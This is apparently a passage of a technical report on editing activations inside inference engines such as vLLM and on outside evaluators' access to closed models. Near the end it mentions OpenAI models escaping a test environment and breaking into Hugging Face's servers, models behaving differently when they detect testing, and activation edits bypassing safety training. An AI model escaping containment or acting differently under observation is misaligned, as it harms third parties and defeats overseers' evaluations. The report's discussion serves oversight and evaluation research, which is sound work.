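A reviewer can read a form in a few seconds and compare it with a list of allowed layers and strengths, but can't tell from the vector's 8,192 numbers what behaviour it will produce. A graph is longer, but it lists every site it reads, writes or saves, so software can check those sites. Ordinary Python is the hardest to review, because the sites it touches may depend on a loop or condition and so be unknown until it runs.

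Edits are easier to debug when they are written as programs. A user can save the activation before and after the edit and compare them, or develop the code on a small local model before sending it to a large one. NNsight can also make a trial pass with arrays that have shapes but no contents, which catches a vector of the wrong length before the job reaches a GPU. The trial pass wouldn't catch a patch applied at "is" instead of "Spain", because the shapes are the same.

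A user who fills in a form can make fewer kinds of mistake than one who writes a program, but can't investigate them. If a vector is applied one token too early, the only sign may be a weak effect, so the host has to report which tokens the edit changed and by how much. The host must also state its conventions, such as whether positions count from 0, which a user writing a program could find out by experiment.

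## Editing activations inside production inference engines: correctness and speed

A researcher's script usually computes one batch and waits for it to finish. Companies that serve a model to many users run it in an inference engine, a program that decides which requests to compute together, stores their KV caches and keeps the GPUs busy. vLLM is a popular open-source engine. In *vLLM.hook*, an IBM slide deck, Ko and Chen (2026) timed activation steering on a small Microsoft model at 25.1 seconds with Hugging Face Transformers, a library used in much research code, and at 2.7 seconds with vLLM.

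vLLM gets this speed by skipping work, reordering it or fixing it in advance. A hook written for an ordinary forward pass may then edit the wrong token, change another user's reply or not run at all, often without an error message.

### Batches that mix requests

vLLM forms a new batch for every forward pass. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, a paper on running interpretability methods inside vLLM, explain that the engine takes prompt tokens from some requests and newly generated tokens from others, and puts them into one array with a row per token.

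Suppose one pass contains Ana's 12-token prompt, a new token of Ben's at position 57 and a new token of Carla's at position 210. The activation array has 14 rows, one per token. Code that edits the last row changes Carla's token, whoever asked for the edit, and code that adds a vector to the whole array steers all three users. In the next pass Ana has only one row, so Ben's next token is in row 2 instead of row 13.

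To edit the activation at position 57 of one request, the software has to know that row 13 of the batch's activations belongs to that request and that the engine has already processed 56 of its tokens. By default, vLLM can also split a long prompt over several passes. If the first piece holds 2,048 tokens, position 3,000 of the prompt is row 952 of the second piece.

vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, solves the first half of this problem with vLLM's own records. According to the project page *vLLM-lens*, the plugin looks up which rows belong to which request and edits only those rows. Blum and colleagues' system, Origami, keeps a table with one bit for each pair of request and edit. It refills the table before every pass, and each edit then acts only on the rows whose bit is set.

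### Prefix caching

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how vLLM avoids recomputing the keys and values for that text. The engine divides the KV cache into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each. When a new request has blocks with the same hashes, vLLM reuses the stored keys and values. When the cache is full, vLLM discards the least recently used blocks.

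*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds that each hash covers the block's own tokens and all earlier ones. It doesn't cover the activations. A steered prompt and an unsteered prompt with the same text therefore have the same hash, and the engine can confuse them in either direction:

- A researcher steers a request that begins with the company's instructions. vLLM stores the edited keys and values, and the next customer's reply builds on them. Because the engine discards the least recently used blocks first, a popular prefix can stay contaminated for as long as customers keep using it.
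- An ordinary request runs first. The researcher's steered request then reuses the stored prompt, and the edit silently does nothing.

Patching sweeps are especially vulnerable to errors from prefix caching, because every run uses the same target prompt. With 16-token blocks, a 100-token prompt fills six blocks and leaves four tokens over. If the unedited baseline runs first, the engine can reuse its cached results for positions 1 to 96 in every later run. Patches at those positions then have an effect of exactly 0, while patches at positions 97 to 100 work. The results would look plausible, as if all the information sat at the end of the prompt.

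An edit at the prompt's last token avoids the second error because the engine has to compute that position to score the next token. But the keys and values it changes could still be stored in a shared block.

The simplest remedy is to turn prefix caching off. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) gives an idea of how much throughput this loses. In its test, 96 requests shared a policy document of about 8,066 tokens, and one detail near the beginning had to change. Rewriting the detail in place meant that the stored blocks after it could not be reused, and only 1.0 percent of lookups found a stored block. Appending a correction at the end kept the hit rate at 98.5 percent. Throughput was 1.6 times as high with the appended correction at a light load and 14.5 times as high when the server was saturated. Each reply had only 64 tokens, so reading the prompt was most of the work. The loss would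 be much smaller with short prompts and long replies.

A better remedy is to include a description of the edit in the hash, starting with the block that contains the first edited position. The edit can't change earlier blocks, so with an edit at position 33, steered and unsteered requests can still share the first two. Activated LoRA does something similar for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes effect partway through the text. Its vLLM version reuses the base model's blocks up to the point where the adapter starts.

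Of these tool builders, only Blum and colleagues mention the problem. They list as a limitation that Origami doesn't support different edits on requests that share a cached prefix. The vLLM-Lens project page, the manual for IBM's vLLM Hook plugin, and Xu and colleagues' account of EasySteer's design don't discuss prefix caching. Users of these tools should switch prefix caching off or test for the problem, for example by running the same steered request before and after an unsteered one.

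Cache steering, which adds a vector once to the stored keys and values, is even harder. In a vLLM forum thread, *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, a user asks for a way to access cache blocks. The reply, apparently from the forum's automated assistant, is that vLLM has no public interface for this and that users would have to modify the engine.

### Recorded computation

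A GPU runs a model as a series of programs called kernels, and the CPU normally launches each one. If the kernels are short, the GPU finishes them faster than the CPU can launch new ones. CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, record the series once and replay it without the CPU launching each kernel. *RoCoKV* (2026) notes that vLLM uses them heavily, and that a graph can't contain any step where the CPU and GPU have to wait for each other. Replay also fixes the arrays' shapes and memory addresses, so the engine records graphs for a set of batch sizes and pads each batch to fit.

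A PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it never runs during replay, when the CPU skips the model's code. The plugin's manual, *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and Chen, 2026), states that PyTorch hooks work only in eager mode, where the CPU launches every kernel. If the engine records a hook's GPU arithmetic along with the graph, replay repeats that arithmetic but not the decisions around it. For example, a hook that checks whether a row belongs to Ben makes that check only once, at recording time.

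To survive replay, an edit has to be arithmetic that is the same in every pass and takes its inputs from fixed places in memory. For steering, the graph can compute

h becomes h + m a v

for every row, where m is 1 if the request asked for the edit at this position and 0 otherwise. Before each pass, the server overwrites m, a and v. It doesn't need a new graph, because only the numbers have changed.

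Origami also supports conditional steering. A kernel at layer 12 compares each token's activation with the condition vector and writes the result into GPU memory, where the steering kernels at layers 15 to 23 read it without involving the CPU. Origami rejects a conditional edit unless the test is at an earlier layer than the write. Blum and colleagues describe a separate test for each token, whereas the original method tests the prompt once to decide whether to steer the whole reply. The two versions could therefore steer different tokens of the same reply.

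Adding a new kind of edit requires restarting the server to record its graphs again, and the server can't answer requests during the restart. Blum and colleagues measured restart times for vLLM of 28 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds with larger models such as Qwen3-32B, with about 70 percent of the time spent recording graphs. Origami records all installed edits at startup and switches them on and off in microseconds.

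EasySteer runs simple additions of a single vector inside the graph. For more complex edits, the engine stops between recorded segments and runs the edit from Python, which Blum and colleagues say lowers throughput by up to 39 percent. They were promoting a competing system, but some loss is expected whenever the CPU takes part in every pass.

Fast kernels can also make a site inaccessible. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists attention weights as inaccessible because the kernels combine several steps and never store these weights in the GPU's main memory. Origami includes a modified kernel that returns the larger weights, but only for reading.

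A hook that only reads activations can still change the output. Yu and colleagues added such hooks to Qwen3-0.6B, running on vLLM in 16-bit precision. Hooks on the residual stream and the MLPs left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on queries and keys changed it slightly. Those hooks forced the engine to store a value that it would otherwise have passed to the next operation at higher precision. An unedited baseline should therefore run with the hooks installed.

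### A residual stream in two tensors

vLLM doesn't always hold the residual stream as one vector. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, a paper on shortening models' reasoning by steering, reports that the engine keeps two tensors (arrays of numbers), called the hidden state and the residual. The hidden state m is the output of the latest component, and the residual r is the sum of everything before it. The stream is h = r + m, and the engine adds the two together when the next layer needs them.

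A hook that edits only m can give the wrong result. For example, suppose r = (3, 1), m = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0), so h = r + m = (4, 3).

| Edit | Correct stream | Stream if the hook edits only m |
|---|---|---|
| add 2v | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| replace with (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (8, 6) |
| project out v | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| cap the amount along v at 3 | (3, 3) | (4, 3) |
| add v, scaled to the activation's length | (9, 3) | (6.2, 3) |

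Adding a fixed vector works because (m + 2v) + r equals h + 2v. Replacement fails because the engine later adds r to the new value. Projection removes only the part along v that the latest component contributed. In the last row, the hook measures the length of m (about 2.2) instead of the length of h (5). A tool that has only added fixed vectors can therefore have this fault for years without anyone noticing.

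Vitenko's hook adds r and m, then edits the sum. On mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLPs, it does this after the engine has combined the MLPs' outputs. Xu and colleagues say that EasySteer's wrapper handles the different output formats of different models, but don't say whether it adds r and m. The manual for vLLM Hook uses the term "hidden states", which could mean m or h.

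A user can check whether a tool reads and writes the whole residual stream by replacing the stream at every position of a prompt after one layer with the activations from another prompt of the same length. Later layers read only this stream, so the model should then give the second prompt's scores, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the tool is reading or writing only part of the stream. Copying a run's own activations back into it is a weaker test, because a tool that reads and writes only the same part of the stream would also pass.

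### Models split across several GPUs

With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds some of every layer's heads and neurons, and after each component the GPUs add up their partial results. Each GPU then has a complete copy of the residual stream, so an edit to the stream has to run on every GPU. If only the first GPU adds a steering vector, its heads read the steered stream while the heads on the second GPU read the old one. vLLM-Lens steers on every GPU but reads activations from only one, since the copies are the same.

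Each GPU holds only some of a layer's heads and neurons. If two GPUs hold 32 heads each, head 40 of the layer is the eighth head on the second GPU. A hook that looks for head 40 on that GPU will fail, and one that zeroes the eighth head on every GPU will also ablate head 8. Yu and colleagues' reading tool labels each piece with the GPU it came from so that the user can reassemble the full vector later. Writing requires splitting the user's vector into the right pieces beforehand.

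Very large models also use pipeline parallelism, in which different GPUs hold different layers. Only the GPUs that hold layer 20 need the vector for that layer. Patching from layer 20 of one prompt into layer 20 of another stays on the same GPUs, but if an edit at layer 20 depends on a condition computed at layer 10, the result of that condition may have to be sent to another GPU.

vLLM-Lens supports both kinds of splitting. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. That was reading only. Vitenko did steer large models on vLLM, up to a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters.

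### Interrupted requests

When KV caches fill the GPU's memory, vLLM preempts some requests, pausing them so that others can finish. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes two ways to resume a preempted request. The engine can copy the cache to other memory and back, which keeps any edits in it. Alternatively, it can delete the cache and recompute it from the text, in which case it processes the already generated tokens as part of a prefill.

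Take a 12-token prompt and suppose the engine interrupts the request after it has generated tokens 13, 14 and 15. To resume, it processes positions 1 to 15 in a single pass. Which positions carry an edit now depends on how the tool worded the instruction:

| Instruction | Edited positions up to 15, no interruption | Edited positions up to 15, after recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| every decode step | 13, 14, 15 | none |
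| last position of every pass | 12, 13, 14, 15 | 15 |
| every position in prefill | 1–12 | 1–15 |
| position 13 onwards | 13, 14, 15 | 13, 14, 15 |

Only the instruction with absolute positions still works correctly. The others can change the model's state in the middle of a reply, depending on how busy the server is, so the same request may get a fully steered reply at one time and a partly steered one at another.

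A condition that the server evaluates over the prompt can also give a different result after recomputation. If it averages the activations of all prefill tokens, the average then includes tokens the model had already generated. The server should store the original decision with the request.

An editing tool can itself cause the engine to interrupt, or preempt, running requests. Blum and colleagues installed sparse autoencoders that took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. With them active, the server could handle about 35 requests at once, compared with about 50 when that memory went to the KV cache. Switching the autoencoders back on under load interrupted 15 running requests. The paper describes how Origami chooses which requests to interrupt, but not how edits apply when the engine recomputes their caches. The vLLM-Lens page, the vLLM Hook manual and the account of EasySteer's design don't mention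 preemption.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model proposes three tokens after position 13, that pass covers positions 13 to 16. A hook that steers the last position edits only position 16, and a hook that treats any pass with more than one token as prefill may skip all four. Selecting tokens by their absolute position in the sequence also avoids these errors.

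In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes tokens and the large model decides which to keep. As long as the edit runs in the checking pass at every position the user named, the output follows the steered model. But the draft model isn't steered, so it will tend to propose tokens that the steered model rejects, and much of the speed gain may disappear. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, as vLLM's blog post *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* explains, and an edit may change this input.

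During speculative decoding, if a rule starts steering when the draft model proposes "however" and the large model then rejects that word, the server has to undo the trigger along with the rejected cache entries.

None of the tool descriptions covers what happens to edits under speculative decoding. vLLM-Lens handles a related problem. The engine often computes a few more tokens than the reply needs, and the plugin removes the extra activations before returning the rest.

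The next table summarizes the information about edits in the vLLM-Lens project page, the EasySteer paper's description of its design, the vLLM Hook manual and the Origami paper. A dash means the source doesn't specify that point.

| Feature | vLLM-Lens | EasySteer | vLLM Hook v1 | Origami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed batches | edits only the requester's rows | settings per request | settings per request | one bit per request and edit |
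| prefix caching | – | – | – | no different edits on a shared prefix |
| CUDA graphs | – (uses PyTorch hooks) | simple additions inside the graph | inside the graph by default | inside the graph |
| tensor parallelism | edits on every GPU | – | – | same graph on every GPU |
| preemption | – | – | – | – |
| speculative decoding | – | – | – | – |

### Three plugins for vLLM

vLLM-Lens works on the residual stream. With each request, the user can send a vector, a list of layers, a list of positions and a strength, and can ask for the stream's activations at chosen layers in return. There is also an option for matching the activation's length. Other sites or operations require changes to the plugin's source code, and its developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens to researchers who need that flexibility.

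The project page shows the plugin being used with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about an activation in words. The user reads an activation from one prompt and sends it back to be added at a marked position in the oracle's prompt. This is close to patching because the activation comes from another run, but the plugin adds it to the existing value instead of replacing it.

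The page doesn't list a replace operation. A user can still patch at one layer by adding the difference between the source's activation and the target's, as on servers that only add vectors. But the run that reads the target's activation may leave the prompt in the prefix cache, and the patched run could then skip the edit.

EasySteer wraps each model layer and changes its output. Its triggers, described earlier, give it the finest control over timing of the three systems. Several vectors can act in the same request, and the user sets a rule for conflicts, such as adding the vectors or giving one priority. Researchers can add new methods through a common interface, so they could implement patching by replacing the existing value with a stored one, though patching isn't among the eight kinds of use that Xu and colleagues demonstrate.

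IBM released version 1 of vLLM Hook in November 2026. Ko and colleagues describe three components, called workers. Two read hidden states or queries and keys, and the third steers. The user sets the steering method, strength, layers and vector in a configuration file and can override them in each request. The manual lists token positions as a setting for reading hidden states but not for steering, so it is unclear whether a user can steer only the last prompt token. Patching between prompts would need a new worker.

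| | vLLM-Lens | EasySteer | vLLM Hook v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| site | residual stream | layer output | hidden states of chosen layers |
| positions for steering | list | positions, tokens, phase | not documented |
| operations | add, with optional length matching | add, or the user's own method | method named in the configuration |
| patching between prompts | by adding a difference | by adding a difference, or with own code | needs a new worker |

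In all three, the user sends the payload with the request. None of them describes a handle that would let one request use activations the server saved from another. Running the source and target in one batch isn't dependable either, because the engine's scheduler determines which requests share a forward pass.

Vitenko's own hook follows a schedule that goes beyond a list of positions. It adds a vector whenever the model ends a paragraph in its reasoning, but only after the first 256 generated tokens, and it scales the vector to the norm of the current activation. Vitenko checked afterwards that the edits had happened at the intended tokens, and compared one group of steered models only with an unsteered run in the same code.

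### How much speed an edit costs

Xu and colleagues tested EasySteer on one GPU with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model answering maths problems. They applied steering vectors at every token, but the vectors contained only zeros, which kept the replies the same length in every setting. The table, calculated from their measurements, gives throughput as a percentage of vLLM's throughput without steering.

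| Edit | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 | Batch, up to 128 | Batch, up to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one vector, one layer | 89 | 86 | 90 | 96 |
| one vector, all 28 layers | 79 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| three vectors, all layers | 66 | 77 | 81 | 91 |

Xu and colleagues highlight the 90.6 percent in the bottom right cell, which is the best of the four results for three vectors. A single short request kept only two thirds of its speed.

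Adding zeros takes as much arithmetic as adding any other numbers, so the test measures speed fairly. It can't show whether the edits worked, because a hook that skipped half the tokens would have produced the same text. The slowdown should be smaller in a large model, where each layer's computation takes longer relative to the addition, but the paper's speed tests used only this small model.

Xu and colleagues also report that, on large batches, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two steering libraries built on Transformers. On a single long request, it was only 1.6 times as fast as repeng, so most of the difference comes from vLLM's batching rather than from how the steering works.

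Blum and colleagues tested Origami on four models with 8 to 123 billion parameters, using 250 prompts and as many simultaneous requests as the server could take. Nine interpretability methods, run one at a time, reduced throughput by 1.84 percent on average. Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2 percent with Origami, 154 percent with NNsight and 443 percent with TransformerLens. They fixed the length of the replies. Without any edits, Origami's output matched vLLM's token for token. They used random vectors where no published ones existed, and checked that steering had the intended effect only for real vectors, such as a refusal vector for Llama, where they confirmed it did.

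NNsight and TransformerLens were equally fast in the 2024 comparison of libraries, which timed one patched pass over 32 prompts. During generation, each pass handles very few tokens per request, and the CPU has to repeat its work on every pass. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per token for vLLM with Llama-3.1-8B, so a hook that adds 7 milliseconds to each pass halves the speed. The delay would be less noticeable in patching experiments with one prefill per prompt than when steering long replies.

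The best-known benchmark of vLLM-Lens measures reading activations. Its developers generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, and collected the activations of all tokens at one layer. The plugin was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM without any reading, so here too the speedup comes from the engine. The developers ran the test on the cluster for which they had optimised the plugin. They compared it with NNsight 0.6.3, the current release at the time, and newer versions have since come out. They also tested an unreleased version of NNsight, which matched their own plugin on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

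Reading activations can slow inference more than steering does, because the activations have to leave the GPU. When Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version of vLLM Hook, it copied the hidden states of every layer to the CPU, pausing the model during the copying. At one request per second, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. In Ko and Chen's demonstration, steering with the plugin took about as long as running vLLM without steering, though the slides don't give the number of prompts or the length of the replies. Version 1 builds both reading and steering into the CUDA graphs. According to its manual, this slows decoding only slightly, but the manual gives no measurements.

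Steering can also change the length of a reply, so tokens per second alone don't determine how long the reply takes. Vitenko's vector cut the number of tokens a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated on school maths problems by 45.8 percent, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. That reduction outweighs any overhead in the EasySteer table, but a vector that lengthened replies would add to the total time.

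### IBM's 12.23 percent

A bar chart in Ko and Chen's slides looks like a measure of how badly inference engines serve interpretability research. It shows "programmability" of 12.23 percent for "vLLM-Eagle" and 100 percent for IBM's own plugin. The chart appears under a heading about the gap between research and practice, which mentions a survey of over 600 papers from six AI conferences between 2023 and June 2026.

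The slides don't define programmability, but it most likely means the share of the surveyed papers whose methods a user could run with each tool. If so, 12.23 percent applies to one way of using vLLM, extracting hidden states through its speculative decoding interface. IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the plugin's code repository, describes this as a feature for extracting activations that requires loading a draft model. It doesn't edit activations. The figure therefore doesn't measure throughput or the share of papers that need write access.

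The score of 100 percent is also hard to interpret. The plugin comes with three workers, and none of them patches between prompts or ablates a head. It could score 100 percent only by counting methods that require the user to write new code, and by that standard a modified copy of vLLM would also score 100 percent. Ko and Chen don't list the papers or the rules for counting them, so nobody can recalculate the figure.

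Blum and colleagues made a much smaller survey that readers can check. They chose ten methods to represent 20 papers and listed what each method reads or writes, where, and under what condition. Seven of the ten write to activations, and three of those write only when a condition holds. Because Blum and colleagues picked the methods themselves, these numbers can't represent the whole field, but the list shows which sites an engine would have to expose. Most of the ten act after the MLP. One needs the heads' queries, keys and values, one needs attention weights, and one changes the scores a mixture-of-experts model uses to choose its experts.

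## What developers of closed models let outsiders change

Anyone with enough GPUs can steer Llama or Qwen, because Meta and Alibaba have published the weights. NDIF runs edits on open-weight models for people without GPUs. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT-6 Astra secret, so outsiders can edit these models' activations only if the company runs the edit for them or lets them work on its systems.

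### Anthropic's steering API

In 2024, Anthropic began testing a "Beta Steering API", which let outside developers change Claude's replies by strengthening individual concepts inside the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*, testers would get a subset of Claude's internal features, documentation, sample code and possibly a Slack channel with the Anthropic team. In return, Anthropic asked them to share their projects and give feedback. It didn't intend the API for production use and said it might change or discontinue it at any time, so testers couldn't count on repeating an experiment later.

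With a menu of features, users can steer towards any concept on the menu. If they can also turn a feature down to zero, they can ablate it. They can't do activation patching, because they can't insert activations from another prompt. They also can't do mean or resample ablation of an attention head, because they can't specify the head or supply a replacement value.

The menu also limits which experimental controls users can run. A user can compare one feature with another at the same strength, but can't add a random vector unless the developer includes one.

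Anthropic's own researchers have had far more freedom than outsiders. *Steering Awareness* (2025) notes that Lindsey ran his concept-injection experiments on production Claude models. He could choose the vectors, layers and token positions. Outsiders who wanted to check his results had to use other models, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did with Qwen.

### The evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

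Outside evaluators have usually tested closed models by sending prompts through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early exceptions, both involving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The investigators could read what the model involved had done, but they couldn't query it, so they couldn't rerun it with a changed prompt or activation.

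The chief executives of both companies then promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. According to OpenAI's general description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff.

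The word "checkpoints" matters most for editing activations. A researcher who can load a checkpoint in a script can attach hooks and make every edit described so far. A researcher who can only send prompts to a checkpoint can't make any of them. The descriptions of the individual agreements point towards sending prompts:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, datasets, records of training runs and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.
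- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results. OpenAI's text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi, grants "sampling relevant checkpoints", transcripts and monitoring records.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists a handful of models, their raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before it answers) and permission to use some of its own tools.
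- **Goodfire**, which sells interpretability software, will analyse model internals during training. Its researchers will have access to internal signals from training runs, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report.

These descriptions leave open whether evaluators may edit activations. Some of Transluce's tools could edit them, but its announcement doesn't mention any that do. Transluce promises to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, so a request to edit activations would become public.

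Goodfire's access comes closest to what patching and steering need, because its work depends on internal signals. Monitoring a training run only requires reading those signals, but debugging a behaviour could also require writing to them, for example to test whether ablating a direction removes the behaviour. However, the main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the agreement because nobody has defined the "deep access" it promises.

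Anthropic's promises are broader but no more specific about activations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. In October it also gave a team of six from METR employee-level access, and Global Security Mag collected security companies' comments on that decision. Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't settled the standards for evaluators' access.

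| Evaluator | Developer | Access described | Experiments this clearly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | code, data, training records, queries to checkpoints | comparing checkpoints' replies |
| METR | OpenAI | samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | comparing checkpoints' replies |
| Transluce | OpenAI | a few models with raw reasoning, test results, some own tools | running its own tests on those models |
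| Goodfire | OpenAI | internal signals during training | reading activations, probably |
| METR | Anthropic | employee-level | depends on which employees |
| Accenture | Anthropic | comparable to an employee's | depends on which employees |

Apollo Research and METR will both have several checkpoints of one closed model, which is what Laubrock needed for patching between checkpoints. However, an evaluator who can only sample from checkpoints can find out when a behaviour appeared during training, but not which layer or part of the prompt is responsible for the change.

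Critics have focused on the gap between these agreements and the promised employee-like access. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope of METR's alignment assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

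### Access levels in the 2026 proposals

Three proposals from 2026 try to define how much access evaluators should get. They differ in how clearly they distinguish writing to activations from reading them.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* defines three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. AL1 pairs text-only access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. In this taxonomy, observing activations is grey-box access and changing them is white-box access, so reading activations falls under AL2 and writing to them under AL3.

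The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term in detail. The paper matches its three access levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On this reading, a developer could meet the state of the art without letting anyone edit an activation. The paper recommends AL3 for models with step-changes in capability, or where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access practical, though none of the three levels grants write access by itself.

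*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades the confidence that an audit provides on four levels, from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. It recommends the first level for leading developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and considers the top two infeasible for now. Its summary lists "model internals" among the things auditors should see, along with training processes, governance records and staff interviews, but has no separate item for changing those internals.

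But their question of trust applies directly to remote editing. An auditor who asks a developer's server to patch layer 40 and gets back two scores has to trust that the edit took place. The check described earlier, which copies in a second prompt's whole residual stream, would catch a faulty tool but not a dishonest server, which could run the second prompt instead. To rule that out, the auditor would have to inspect the software or run it themselves.

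Charnock and colleagues recommend, without listing techniques, that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If a developer's alignment researchers steer its models, this standard would entitle evaluators to do so too. But a developer could comply with the wording by comparing evaluators to risk assessors who never touch activations. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators receive any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. This rule would be more useful if it also covered requests to run experiments.

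### Why outsiders want to edit closed models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are insufficient for mechanistic interpretability. Open weights are sometimes sufficient, though researchers may also need the training data or code. Behavioural research on closed models is possible in principle, but it faces difficulties that would also affect research through a write interface.

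Closed models change over time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether a number is prime, on which performance differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model changed between the source run and the target run, patching would mix activations from two sets of weights. A steering vector made with one version may also not work in the next. An interface therefore has to let the user choose an exact version and return an error once that version is gone. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider of closed models that offers both a choice of exact version and a commitment to keep old versions available.

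A closed model also comes with other components, such as hidden instructions and filters on its output. If a steering vector makes the model write something that a filter then blocks, the user may conclude that the vector failed. For editing experiments, the developer would have to switch these components off or report what each one did.

Write access could also help with safety testing. Apollo Research's work with OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. Apollo's later *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model from outside isn't enough. An evaluator who can only send prompts has to make the test more realistic and hope that the model doesn't notice. With write access, the evaluator could look for a direction that represents "this is a test",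 ablate it, and see whether the model still behaves well.

Such an experiment would need controls, because the model may misbehave after the edit only because the edit damaged it in some other way. The evaluator would therefore also have to ablate directions of equal effect on unrelated subjects. A developer can run the same experiment, but then the public has to trust the developer's report of the result and its choice of controls.

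### Reasons to refuse, and replies

#### Model secrets

Developers keep the size and design of their models secret, but a model's scores can reveal some of this. *Expanding External Access* cites work that used log-probabilities to infer architectural details. The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to produce a score for each token, so the scores can't vary in more independent ways than the stream has numbers. Suppose a stream contains two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens with scores a, b and a + b. The streams (3, 1) and (2, 5) give the scores (3, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 7). Someone who collects enough of these scores can see that the third is always the sum of the other two, and infer that the stream is two numbers wide.

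For a stream 8,192 numbers wide, this takes about 8,200 complete lists of scores. But a patching experiment needs only the difference between two answers' scores. At one difference per run, the same inference would need about 8,200 prompts times 8,200 tokens, or 67 million runs, compared with 8,000 for the patching sweep described earlier. So a developer who returns only that difference can support patching while making this kind of inference take far more runs.

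Letting users send their own vectors reveals the width of the stream, because a vector has to match that width to fit. The server can avoid this by making the vector from the user's prompts and returning a handle to it. Layer numbers reveal the model's depth, which a developer could hide by offering a few named sites instead. Edits near the last layer are riskier, since the scores then depend on little except the user's vector and the secret matrix. Researchers would lose little if the developer refused these edits, because a patch at the last position there is bound to change the answer anyway.

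#### Trained safeguards

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) warns that someone with access to a model's activations can bypass its safety training without retraining the model. This is a strong reason not to offer unrestricted editing to the public. It is a weaker reason to refuse vetted evaluators because, as Charnock and colleagues note, developers have already given some of them versions of their models without refusals or other guardrails.

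#### Engineering cost

A developer needs staff to build the interface, supervise its users and answer their questions, and *Expanding External Access* warns that few employees may have both the experience and the time. The problems described earlier with prefix caching, recorded computation and interrupted requests also complicate adding edits to a fast engine. But Anthropic already had software for steering Claude in 2024, when it offered the API, and Lindsey's experiments also required such software. Tools for internal researchers are probably less robust than a public product, but that matters less for ten evaluators than for thousands of customers.

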